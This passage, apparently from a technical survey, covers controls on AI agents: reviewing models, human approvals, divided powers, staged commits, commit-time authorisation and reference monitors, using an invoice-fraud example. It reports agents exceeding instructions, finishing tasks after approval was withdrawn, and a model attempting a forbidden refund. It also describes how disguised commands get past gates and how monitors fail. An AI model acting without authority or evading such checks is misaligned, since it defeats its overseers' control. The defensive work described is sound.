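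Changing the source of information can matter more than changing the model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had agents propose changes to simulated business systems, such as restarting a failed job. Two reviewers had to approve each change. The researchers varied whether the second reviewer was a different model and whether it read an independent copy of the data. This table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both reviewers approved:

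| Second reviewer | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The benefit of an independent copy came from cases where the shared data was out of date. In those cases, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals when both read the same source, and 7.3% when one read an independent copy. When every source was out of date, they still approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals.

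The experiment's design favours independent sources, because the researchers put faults into the shared data. The reviewers were small models, with about four billion parameters each. The effect did not appear in a second test on financial tables. In that test, one reviewer rejected everything and the other approved slightly more wrong answers when it had the correct table, so an independent source is useful only to a reviewer that can interpret it.

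Someone must also have the power to act on a second source. When Zheng and colleagues showed the independent data to agents that had made unsafe proposals and let them try again, 69.8% of the proposals were still unsafe.

### What a reviewing model should see

A reviewer can avoid some planted instructions if it isn't given the text that contains them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Instructions hidden in a file therefore never reach it directly, and the agent's explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions with this limited input than when it received everything.

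This reviewer mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also cannot detect where a value came from. If the accounts agent asks to pay invoice 318, the agent may have found that number in the ledger or made it up, so the payment tool has to look it up in the ledger.

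When one agent starts another, the new agent receives its creator's instructions as if a user had written them, so a reviewer that sees only the new agent's conversation would treat every task as authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the check when an agent delegates a task, while the user's original request is still visible, and again when the result comes back.

*L3M*, the Amazon harness, instead lets the agent respond to its reviewer's objections. The reviewer judges the proposed call and the agent's reason for it. The agent can then withdraw the call, use a safer tool or defend its choice. In tests on 37 command-line tasks, the reviewer approved about two thirds of shell calls in the first round, and about nine in ten second rounds ended in approval. These were ordinary tasks, so most of the reversals may have been correct. But a hijacked agent would also give reasons, and the tests did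 not measure how often bad reasons would persuade the reviewer. Review also increased the number of model calls by about 85%.

### People who approve

A person brings different knowledge to a decision, but only if they examine it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

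An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' attention also faded, and the share of commands they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

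| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The model alone missed 116 commands, and the model and the person together missed 110. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.09, so shared mistakes were not the main problem. The person added little because they approved nearly everything, and even an independent reviewer who does that will catch very little.

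Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. An accountant who is responsible for the payments may be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

Frequent permission requests can also lead people to remove the check. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point turned off the requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

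People object much more often when the agent shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan shows the purpose of the work, although people may also reject one because they prefer another approach. *L3M* tries to save human attention by asking a person only when the agent and the reviewing model still disagree, which happened for 2.4% of reviewed calls. The person then sees the call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict. The weakness is that the person isn't asked about a harmful call if both models accept it.

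Someone who approves a payment should get the bank account details and supporting documents from the company's records, because a summary by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent made. The approver also needs time to read them, and the approval should cover only the payment on the screen. An office could measure how well this works by occasionally adding false invoices that the payment tool will never pay and counting how many the approvers catch.

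### Dividing powers instead of reviewing

Review fails if the reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent. Dividing an agent's powers between two parties can limit the damage even when both are fooled, provided that their combined powers and the channel between them are narrow. Separating invoice entry from payment does not meet this condition, because two fooled agents could still pay Harrow together. *L3M* describes three divisions that come closer to meeting it.

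One way to divide duties is to separate building software from running it. A builder agent writes and compiles code but cannot run the finished program. Aiming to limit damage, a separate runner agent executes the program without being able to change it, has no network access, and can write only to a new output folder. If planted text hijacks the builder, the bad program does nothing until someone hands it to the runner, and then it can affect only that folder. Compiling can itself execute code, so the builder needs its own sandbox.

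Another division protects private data. A private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. A researcher agent can search the web but cannot read the project, and the two communicate only by mail. Let S be the private data, M the private agent's messages, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information. If the messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, then

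I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H measures how much information the messages can carry. The researcher can't reveal more about the private data than it received, no matter how much it sends. With 200 bytes of mail, the limit is 1,600 bits, which is too little to leak the whole project but more than enough to leak a password or a bank account number.

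The bound also assumes that the agents have no other channel. The timing or number of messages could carry extra information, and *L3M* does not yet enforce a limit on the total. An accounts office could use the same arrangement to look up new suppliers. The researcher would receive only the supplier's name and never see the ledger.

A quarantined reader protects an agent from planted text. A small program gives an untrusted web page to a new agent that has no access to files or the network, and asks it one question, such as whether the page reports a certain kind of fault. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" and treats any other reply as "unclear". The page can still cause a wrong answer, but it can pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent that acts, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more.

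The office needs at least an invoice number, an order number and an amount to process an invoice, so three words are not enough. A quarantined reader could return these fields in a fixed form for matching. Each extra field gives the invoice's author more influence, so the form should leave out the bank account, which pay_invoice takes from the supplier list anyway.

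## Staging, approving and committing a group of actions

An approver who sees one action at a time may miss what several actions do together. The alternative is to have the agent prepare a whole group of actions without carrying them out, and then make one decision about the group. This takes four stages:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works on a copy of the records. The harness holds back payments, emails and anything else that would leave the company.
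2. **Show.** Ordinary software compares the copy with the real records and lists the net changes, along with everything that is waiting to go out.
3. **Approve.** Someone other than the agent accepts or rejects exactly that list.
4. **Commit or discard.** The system makes all the changes and releases what it held back, or it throws the copy away.

### What the net result reveals

Let s₀ be the state of the records before the agent starts and sᵢ the state after its i-th action. A check on each call covers one small change at a time, from sᵢ₋₁ to sᵢ, while a net review of n actions covers the whole change from s₀ to sₙ, plus the list of outgoing items.

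| Actions | How each step looks alone | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a document, delete the original, delete all archives | Routine tidying | The document is gone and no copy remains |
| Add Harrow, then approve and pay three of its invoices for $4,800 | One new supplier and three invoices under the $5,000 limit | $14,400 goes to a supplier that did not exist this morning |
| Change a supplier's bank account, pay an invoice, change the account back | Two corrections and an ordinary payment | The supplier list is unchanged, but the money goes to a different account |

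The first row is the file deletion from STAC. A net review catches it without a rule about the order of steps. The temporary archive exists neither before nor after the actions, so it doesn't appear in the comparison, and the reviewer sees only that the document has disappeared.

In the third row, a comparison of the records alone would miss the diversion, because the agent restored the supplier's details. The list of outgoing payments therefore has to show the actual account number, not just the supplier's name.

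A net review can miss leaks and fraud. Reading a file changes nothing, so the reviewer will spot a leak only by recognising the data in an outgoing message. The original Harrow fraud would still look like an honest first bill, although an approver who saw a new supplier and a payment to it side by side might ask who ordered the work. Reviewers also tend to skim long lists. Software can help by adding up the payments to each supplier and putting new bank accounts at the top.

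### All or nothing

The last stage relies on atomicity, which databases have offered for decades. A group of changes is atomic if either all of them take effect or none do. If a program crashes after withdrawing $100 from one account but before depositing it in another, an atomic database restores the $100 to the first account. The changes are provisional until a single commit makes them permanent, and the database can roll them back at any point before then.

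A well-formed transaction such as pay_invoice should already update the company's own records atomically. Staging extends this atomicity to a group of actions that the agent put together itself and that no reviewer certified in advance. The system can then check the whole group against an invariant, such as the monthly budget, before it pays the first invoice.

Atomicity prevents a half-finished result, such as an invoice that the ledger marks as paid although the payment failed. It does not make a group of changes correct, so the changes in the Harrow fraud would commit just as those in an honest payment would.

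A database can also roll back only its own records. It cannot undo a transfer that a bank has received or an email that a supplier has read.

### Sagas and compensating actions

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a weaker arrangement for tasks that run too long for one transaction. A saga is a series of small transactions that each commit immediately, and each has a compensating action that reverses its effect. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt this to language-model agents. They pair transactions T₁ to Tₙ with compensating actions C₁ to Cₙ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs

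Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

The system undoes completed steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel but fails to book a train, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

A compensating action is a new action, and it may not restore the original situation.

| Step in accounts payable | Compensating action | What remains |
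|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice | Post a reversing entry | Both entries, which auditors prefer to a deletion |
| Pay the supplier | Ask for a refund | A loss, if the supplier refuses or has vanished |
| Email the supplier's bank details to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete them | The stranger has seen them |

Other people can also act on the intermediate state. A colleague might see the invoice in the ledger and release a delivery before the system reverses the entry.

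Sagas protect against failed steps. No step fails in the Harrow fraud, so compensation would not start until someone judged the result and rejected it. The compensating tools also need the same checks as the original ones, since an agent that can reverse any invoice can erase a real debt from the books.

### Agent systems with undo

In *GoEX*, an early proposal for agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check its code beforehand. Their system therefore lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to reverse the action, for example by copying an email before deleting it. Where an action can't be undone, they limit the possible damage, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. Acting first suits file edits better than payments, because businesses often fail to recover stolen money.

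Undoing actions also requires an accurate record of what the agent did. SagaLLM stores each operation's inputs, outputs and dependencies outside the model, so cancelling an operation later does not depend on the model's memory. Chang and Geng show the risk of relying on that memory with an example about planning a family dinner in Boston. After one guest's flight was delayed, Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and served dinner half an hour late, even though the conversation included all of these constraints. The example dates from March 2025 and tests planning, not the reversal of real bookings, so it supports keeping outside records more than it supports sagas.

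*SAFEFLOW* (2025) keeps a similar log and a graph of the dependencies between steps. When one step fails, the system rolls back or replans only the steps that depend on it. STRATUS (2025) uses agents to repair cloud services and requires that their changes not leave a service worse off. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this "no-regression" property as a form of rollback. It also found that the evidence for such practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

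### Holding back what cannot be undone

It is safer to wait before sending emails or payments. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a layer between agents and their tools that handles each action according to whether the system can delay or reverse it.

- It carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, immediately, and compensates for them if the group fails.
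- It keeps delayable changes, such as edits to local files, in a buffer and applies them at commit.
- It holds irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, until commit. Meanwhile the agent receives a reply saying that the action is queued.

Before committing a group, Atomix seals it so that nobody can add to it. It then waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. This matters when two agents share a budget with $10,000 left and each prepares $6,000 of payments. Both groups look acceptable until one commits. Atomix would then abort the other because it relied on an outdated total.

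Mohammadi and colleagues tested holding back irreversible actions in a workflow that included sending an email. They cancelled the workflow in 500 trials, for five different reasons, and counted how often the email went out anyway.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and retry | 200 |
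| Atomix, with email mislabelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails it should have sent. Two older techniques matched Atomix's result of zero but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The result for mislabelled email shows how much the outcome depends on the person who classifies the tools.

In a separate test on 30 customer-service tasks, the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail, a deliberately extreme rate. The agent used GPT-4.1, an old model. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 53% for returning to a checkpoint and 0% to 7% for six other methods. The email results are therefore stronger evidence for Atomix than its recovery from faults.

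Even Atomix cannot make several irreversible actions atomic. It releases them one after another, so if the first of three payments goes through and the second fails, the group is only partly complete. For an all-or-nothing result, each service would have to guarantee that it can act, then wait for a joint signal before acting. Email servers and most web services do not offer this. Mohammadi and colleagues limit the damage by stopping after repeated failures and recording which actions went out. An accounts office can also put the actions in a sensible order, such as paying a supplier before sending the email that announces the payment.

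Waiting can also block the agent. If it needs a supplier's answer before it can continue, it cannot keep its question in the queue, so the group has to end at the question and the approver sees the rest of the task later as a separate group. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping one phase of an agent's work at a time rather than a whole long task.

Atomix provides a place for a final check on the sealed group, but users decide what to check. A company would attach a net review there.

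### The gap between check and use

An approval is useful only if the system then does what the approver accepted. This can fail if something changes between approval and execution, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. If a manager approves a payment file at 10:00 and the bank receives it at 10:05, anyone who can edit the file in between can redirect the money.

Several popular agent products have had such flaws. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 published security notices about flaws in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all of which the vendors have since fixed. In five cases, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw still accepted a user's approval to run a script after someone had rewritten the script.

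The other 12 needed no change, because the product did something other than what the user had approved. Cursor showed a command but hid some of its arguments. Claude Code users could approve a plug-in at one exact version and get a different version from a branch with a matching name. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 notices, so the collection shows that these failures occur but not how common they are.

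### Jing's four-role system

Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher in China, built a system that closes part of this gap and tested it in unusual detail. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, places four roles between the agent and the operating system:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate answers allow, ask or deny, according to 17 fixed rules.
- The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
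- The auditor regularly reviews the log and reports unresolved items.

The gate and executor are ordinary code. An agent can submit a command as text or as a form with a fixed type of operation, full file paths and typed arguments. The form is easier to check because the gate does not have to work out what a line of shell code will do.

Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run. When the gate approves a file, it stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. The executor computes the hash again just before running the file, and changing even one character produces a different hash. An approval also works only once. The executor records the use, so a fault in a later step cannot make the approval valid again. For a payment file, these two rules would stop an agent from changing a bank account in the file after approval or sending the file twice.

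Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, 31 attacks on the approval process, and 32 tests with a fault, such as a missing policy file. Eight versions of the system went through these tests, and these five show the main steps.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 98.3% | 0% |
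| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Plus a second check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| Plus the operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The attack figures cover the 117 disguised commands that could run. An attack counts as successful if the gate allowed the command or asked for approval, because the agent might approve its own request. Fewer attacks would succeed if an attentive person answered those requests.

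The byte check worked as Jing intended, raising the share of attacks on the approval process that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It did not affect disguised commands. Before this fix, two of seven altered files deleted a decoy file. Afterwards, none of the seven ran.

#### The sandbox's share

The fall from 30.8% to 7.7% came from the sandbox, not from the division of roles. Fixed rules about text are weak because the same command can be written in many ways. An attacker can use a short form of a folder's name, or delete a file with Python instead of the shell. The sandbox checks where the program is trying to write, so most of these disguises make no difference. This is a reason to prefer narrow tools like pay_invoice, which leave the agent no command to disguise.

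The 7.7% comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The close match is misleading because the model had not predicted that any of these five would succeed. One deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, on a different disk volume where the sandbox did not block deletion. A direct comparison is more convincing. When Jing switched the sandbox off, 45 of 88 attacks went from refused to executed.

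The refusals of harmless tasks also came from the sandbox. The gate allowed the agent to write to a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writes only to the current working folder. This mismatch caused 6 refusals in 54 tasks, and a company could probably reduce that number by allowing the same folders in both.

#### Telling the model to ask

For comparison, Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to seek approval before any dangerous action, and had them judge 150 of the cases five times each. Together, the three models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

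This figure shows how rarely the models refused outright, but it overstates how often they ignored the instruction. Under the same counting rule, a model that asked for approval, as instructed, still counts as having permitted the action. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 100% because it never refused, but about a third of its answers across all cases were requests for approval. The models' inconsistency is better evidence against relying on prompts. Depending on the model, all five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

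#### Defects and lost records

The tests exposed four defects that Jing had not found by reviewing the design.

| Defect | Effect | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variable in the gate | Some requests always failed, which made the system look stricter | Those requests work |
| Approval covered the description of an action, not the file | An agent could swap the file after approval | The system checks the file's bytes |
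| Approvals did not expire after use | The system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one | It blocked 100% |
| Several programs could write to the log at once | Records disappeared | No records lost in tests with up to eight writers |

The lost records matter most for an accounts office, because reconciliation and separation of duties depend on a complete history. When two programs wrote at once, 9.66% of the records were lost without warning, and when eight did, 31.32% were lost. A lock that lets one program write at a time prevented the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Damaged lines posed a similar risk, because the software skipped them when reading the log unless a separate check counted them.

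Jing did all of this work alone on one Windows computer, and wrote both the defence and the attacks. Jing did not test agents that collude, and assumed that the attacker cannot alter the gate, its rules or the log. Most of the cases concern a single dangerous command or a misused approval, so the results do not show how well the system would stop harmful combinations of actions.

### Authorising at the moment of commitment

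A payment file can stay the same while the reason for approving it disappears. The approver may withdraw, or the supplier may change banks. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes an action permanent. At that moment, the system must find at least one complete justification with five parts:

| Part | Example for a payment |
|---|---|
| A live approval | Omar approved the payment and has not withdrawn |
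| Current facts | The supplier's bank account is still the one Omar saw |
| Finished earlier steps | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
| An exact match | The invoice, amount and account are those in the approval |
| A valid route | Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent |

All five parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose Dana approves a payment to a supplier's old account. The supplier's details change, Omar approves a payment to the new account, and then Omar withdraws his approval. A careless program might check whether any approval is live and find Dana's, then check whether any approval names the current account and find Omar's. Both checks would pass, even though nobody now approves a payment to the new account. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by labelling each piece of evidence with the approval it supports, and has proved in the proof-checking language Lean that evidence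 mixed from different approvals then fails.

#### What agents did when approval changed

Santos-Grueiro tested whether models would notice such changes themselves. Agents worked through 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often the agent finished the task without authority when nothing in the system stopped it.

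| Model | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many requests. Without a notice, an agent sometimes had no way to learn of the change. In other runs, it could have found out by rereading the record but did not. The stronger models obeyed when they had the information, so the main weakness was missing information rather than disobedience. A tool for checking the approval's status helped only the models that used it. GPT's unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2, but Sonnet's fell only from 30 to 22.

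Notices cannot replace the final check, because an approver may withdraw after the agent last looks. In another test, agents fixed software bugs and tried to publish the result after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 times when the system checked only that the files were unchanged. When the system checked permission at commitment, none of the 12 attempts reached the production site. After the refusal, the agent continued in 11 cases by publishing to a test site for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

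The check also exposed a problem with approving actions separately. All five models sent two changes to the same record at once, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. Standard software made the second change anyway, but the protected system rejected it. An office that wants both changes should approve them as one group.

#### When approvals and payments are on different systems

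A payment system can lock its own records while it checks them, but it cannot lock an approval that another service holds. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. The payment system uses up the reservation in the same step that makes the payment. If the approver withdraws approval after the service issues the reservation, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires.

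Shortening the reservation reduces that risk but causes more failures. When 16 programs changed different records on cloud servers, 95% to 97% of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within one second. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change made the other approvals out of date. Tying an approval only to the facts that matter, such as the bank account, would avoid some of these refusals.

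The method added less than a millisecond on average to actions that took about 50 milliseconds. It works only if every change passes through the check and the company has listed every fact an approval depends on. The system does not check unlisted facts, so it would miss a missing warehouse receipt if nobody had listed the receipt as a requirement.

### Signed payment mandates

When an agent buys something, the customer, merchant and bank cannot all rely on one company's approval system, so Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them signed documents to check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these documents mandates and defines two kinds. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers how the agent may pay. PayPal describes an earlier version with three kinds, called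 Cart, Intent and Payment Mandates.

Each mandate can be closed, covering one final purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose. If the customer is present, the merchant signs the final checkout, and the customer sees it and signs closed mandates for it. If the customer is away, they sign open mandates in advance. The agent later chooses a purchase and signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the companies check those against the customer's limits.

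| | What a closed mandate fixes | What an open mandate leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The merchant's exact checkout | Which purchase to make within the customer's limits |
| Payment Mandate | The payee, amount, payment method and checkout | The exact payee, amount, method and date, within any limits set |

The closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If the merchant or agent changes the checkout after approval, the hash no longer matches. Jing's system protects a file in the same way, but here companies that do not trust each other can all check the hash.

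AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows an open mandate to limit the permitted payees, the range for each amount, the total budget, and how often and between which dates the agent may pay. A limit applies only if the mandate includes it, so an open mandate with a budget but no list of payees lets the agent choose whom to pay. The terms also have to be unambiguous. AP2 requires each amount in the range to be written as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50.

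When a mandate sets a budget, a company checking one payment must know how much the agent has already spent under that mandate, and AP2 requires the company to keep a running total. If two payment companies accepted the same mandate without sharing their totals, an agent might be able to spend the budget twice.

The rule against reuse has a similar weakness. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected and the agent has received the rejection. But the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker may ignore the rule. To enforce it, the companies that receive the mandates would have to record each use and refuse the next, as Jing's executor does. Payments that the customer wants to repeat need an explicit limit on how often they can be made.

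AP2 separates one duty from the agent. The screen on which the customer reads and signs a mandate must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The agent still writes the proposed terms, so the customer has to read them. One company may also fill several or all of the protocol's roles, and the signatures then give less protection against that company.

Suppose the accounts office signs an open mandate for payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on its list, with a monthly budget of $10,000. If a person keeps the list and Harrow is not on it, the agent cannot pay Harrow. The agent also cannot pay three invoices for $4,800 in one month. But if Harrow is on the list, Harrow can sign a checkout for maintenance it never did. If the agent accepts the checkout, every signature and hash is correct, and the office still pays $4,800 for work that was not done.

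## Rules over the order of actions

An approval protects a payment only if it comes before the payment and from the right party. The pay_invoice tool checks this in its own code, but a company may want one rule to cover several tools, including some it did not write. The company can write the requirement as a sequence rule, which allows or blocks an action based on the actions before it. A reference monitor, a component outside the model that the agent cannot bypass, enforces the rule by checking every action before it takes effect. Sandhu's transaction control expressions attach such rules to single records, while a monitor can apply them to all of an agent's actions.

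### What a monitor can stop

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and can only stop it. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it might have done instead. Schneider derived three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet:

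1. The rule judges each trace by itself, without comparing it with other traces.
2. If a trace breaks the rule, every continuation of that trace breaks it too.
3. If a trace breaks the rule, it does so after a finite number of steps.

Let P(t) mean that trace t obeys the rule, and let tu be t followed by further steps u. Condition 2 then means that if P(t) is false, P(tu) is false for every u. The condition is necessary because if the monitor allowed a bad trace that a later step could repair, the program might end before that step.

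A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce any other kind of property.

| Rule | Enforceable by stopping the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays an invoice before someone else approves it | Yes | The early payment is a definite bad step |
| The office eventually pays every approved invoice | No | The payment could always come later, so no finite trace breaks the rule |
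| The office pays every approved invoice within 30 days | No | Day 31 is a definite violation, but the monitor cannot stop the calendar |
| No email reveals the bank balance | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have written with a different balance |

Rules that depend on a user's past actions, such as dynamic separation of duties, usually belong in the first row. Basin (2012) gives history-based access control as an example of a safety property.

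Schneider also introduced the security automaton, a way to write these rules. It has a set of states and arrows that show which steps lead from one state to another. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. If the current state has no arrow for the program's next step, the monitor stops the program before it takes that step.

For agent A and invoice i, the rule "no payment before an approval by someone else" needs two states:

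```
start --> WAITING --- someone other than A approves i ---> APPROVED

WAITING:   any other step, except "A pays i", stays in WAITING
APPROVED:  any step stays in APPROVED
```

In the Harrow fraud, A adds the supplier, enters the invoice and approves it. The automaton stays in WAITING because the approval came from A. WAITING has no arrow for A's payment, so the monitor blocks it. If Omar approves the invoice instead, the automaton moves to APPROVED and A can pay.

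To prevent double payment, this small automaton still needs a PAID state with no arrow for another payment. Any change to an approved invoice should also lead back to WAITING. The office needs one copy of the automaton for each invoice, and a monitor can store these copies as a table of variables. The monitor can also run many automata at once and allow a step only if all of them allow it.

Enforcement works only if the monitor can stop the program and the program cannot alter the monitor. The definition of each step must also be complete. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of Omar's approval, which does not appear among the agent's own tool calls.

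Most agent monitors refuse a call and tell the model why, instead of ending the run. According to Schneider, adding this option does not let a monitor enforce any more rules.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor with more control over the trace can enforce more rules. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They required that a monitor's output always obey the rule and that the monitor not change the meaning of a trace that already obeys it.

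Suppose every payment must have a ledger entry, and the agent makes the payment before the entry. After the payment, the trace breaks the rule until the entry repairs it, so this is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to block every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment back and pretend that it went through:

| Agent's step | What the monitor releases |
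|---|---|
| Pay invoice 318 | Nothing yet |
| Record the payment of 318 | The payment of 318, then its ledger entry |
| Pay invoice 319 | Nothing yet |
| Stop without recording 319 | Nothing, so the money stays in the account |

Ligatti and colleagues call rules like this renewal properties. An endless trace obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. In the example, this happens because the agent keeps returning to a point where every payment has an entry. All safety properties are renewal properties, but some useful rules are not. Suppose an office must eventually settle every invoice it enters, but always enters the next one before settling the previous one. It settles every invoice, but once it enters the first invoice, at least one is always outstanding, so a monitor that waited until none were outstanding would hold everything back forever.

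Ligatti and colleagues note that holding actions back also fails if the agent needs a real answer from outside. Atomix has the same limit. A monitor also cannot insert some actions. For example, it cannot insert Omar's approval without his signing key.

### Why secrecy is not a property of one trace

Suppose an agent reads the company's bank balance and then emails a supplier that the company will pay on Friday. If the agent would write this whatever the balance is, the email reveals nothing about the balance. But if it would write "Friday" only when the balance is above $1 million, the email reveals that the company has more than that. The trace is the same in both cases because it records only that the agent read the balance and sent "Friday", not what it would have written if the balance had been lower.

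Secrecy is therefore a condition on the whole set of runs that an agent could produce. Schneider's argument starts with the set of all conceivable traces, in which every balance occurs with every email, so an email gives no information about the balance. If traces are removed until each email occurs only with certain balances, an email does give information about the balance, even though every remaining trace was in the original set. If secrecy were a condition on single traces, removing traces could never break it.

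A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as "no email after reading the balance", but this rule also blocks harmless emails.

### Two invoices with the same trace

A simpler reason a monitor can miss fraud is that the trace may not contain the deciding fact. Here, Harrow is a real maintenance firm in one run and a shell company in the other.

| | Real invoice | Forged invoice |
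|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The building manager orders $4,800 of repairs from Harrow | The same |
| Step 2 | The agent enters Harrow's invoice for $4,800 | The same |
| Step 3 | The manager confirms the repairs | The same |
| Step 4 | Omar approves the invoice | The same |
| Step 5 | The agent pays | The same |
| Outside the trace | Harrow repaired the boiler | The manager lied, and the boiler is still broken |

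If a run that pays a real invoice and a run that pays a forged one leave the same trace, any rule that decides from the trace alone must allow both payments or block both. This is true in any rule language, with any amount of computing power, and when a language model judges the trace. Blocking at random does not help, because a monitor that blocks a third of such invoices catches a third of the forgeries and delays a third of the real bills.

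Often the two kinds of run leave traces that overlap only in part. A rule can then do better, up to a limit:

share of harmful runs blocked − false alarm rate ≤ d.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that the rule blocks. The quantity d is the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between the probability that a harmful run leaves a trace in the set and the probability that a harmless run does. It is 0 if both kinds of run leave the same traces equally often, and 1 if their traces never overlap.

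To separate the two invoices, the office needs another observation in the trace, such as an independent inspection of the boiler.

### Checking calls while the model writes them

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, presented Agent-C, which enforces sequence rules as the model generates a tool call. Two rules for the accounts agent might look like this:

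```
Before(pay(invoice = i), True, match(invoice = j), i == j)
Forall(pay(invoice = i), state(approved_by_another(i)) == true)
```

The "Before" rule requires the agent to match an invoice to its order and receipt before paying the invoice. The "Forall" rule covers every payment and looks up the approval in the company's records, because the approval does not come from the agent.

Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. It then checks the formula with a solver, a program that finds out whether a formula can be true. If the call breaks a rule, an open-weight model can go back to the start of the call and generate another. Commercial services do not give enough access for this, so with them Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error instead of running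 the call.

The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to do this even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

| Model | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
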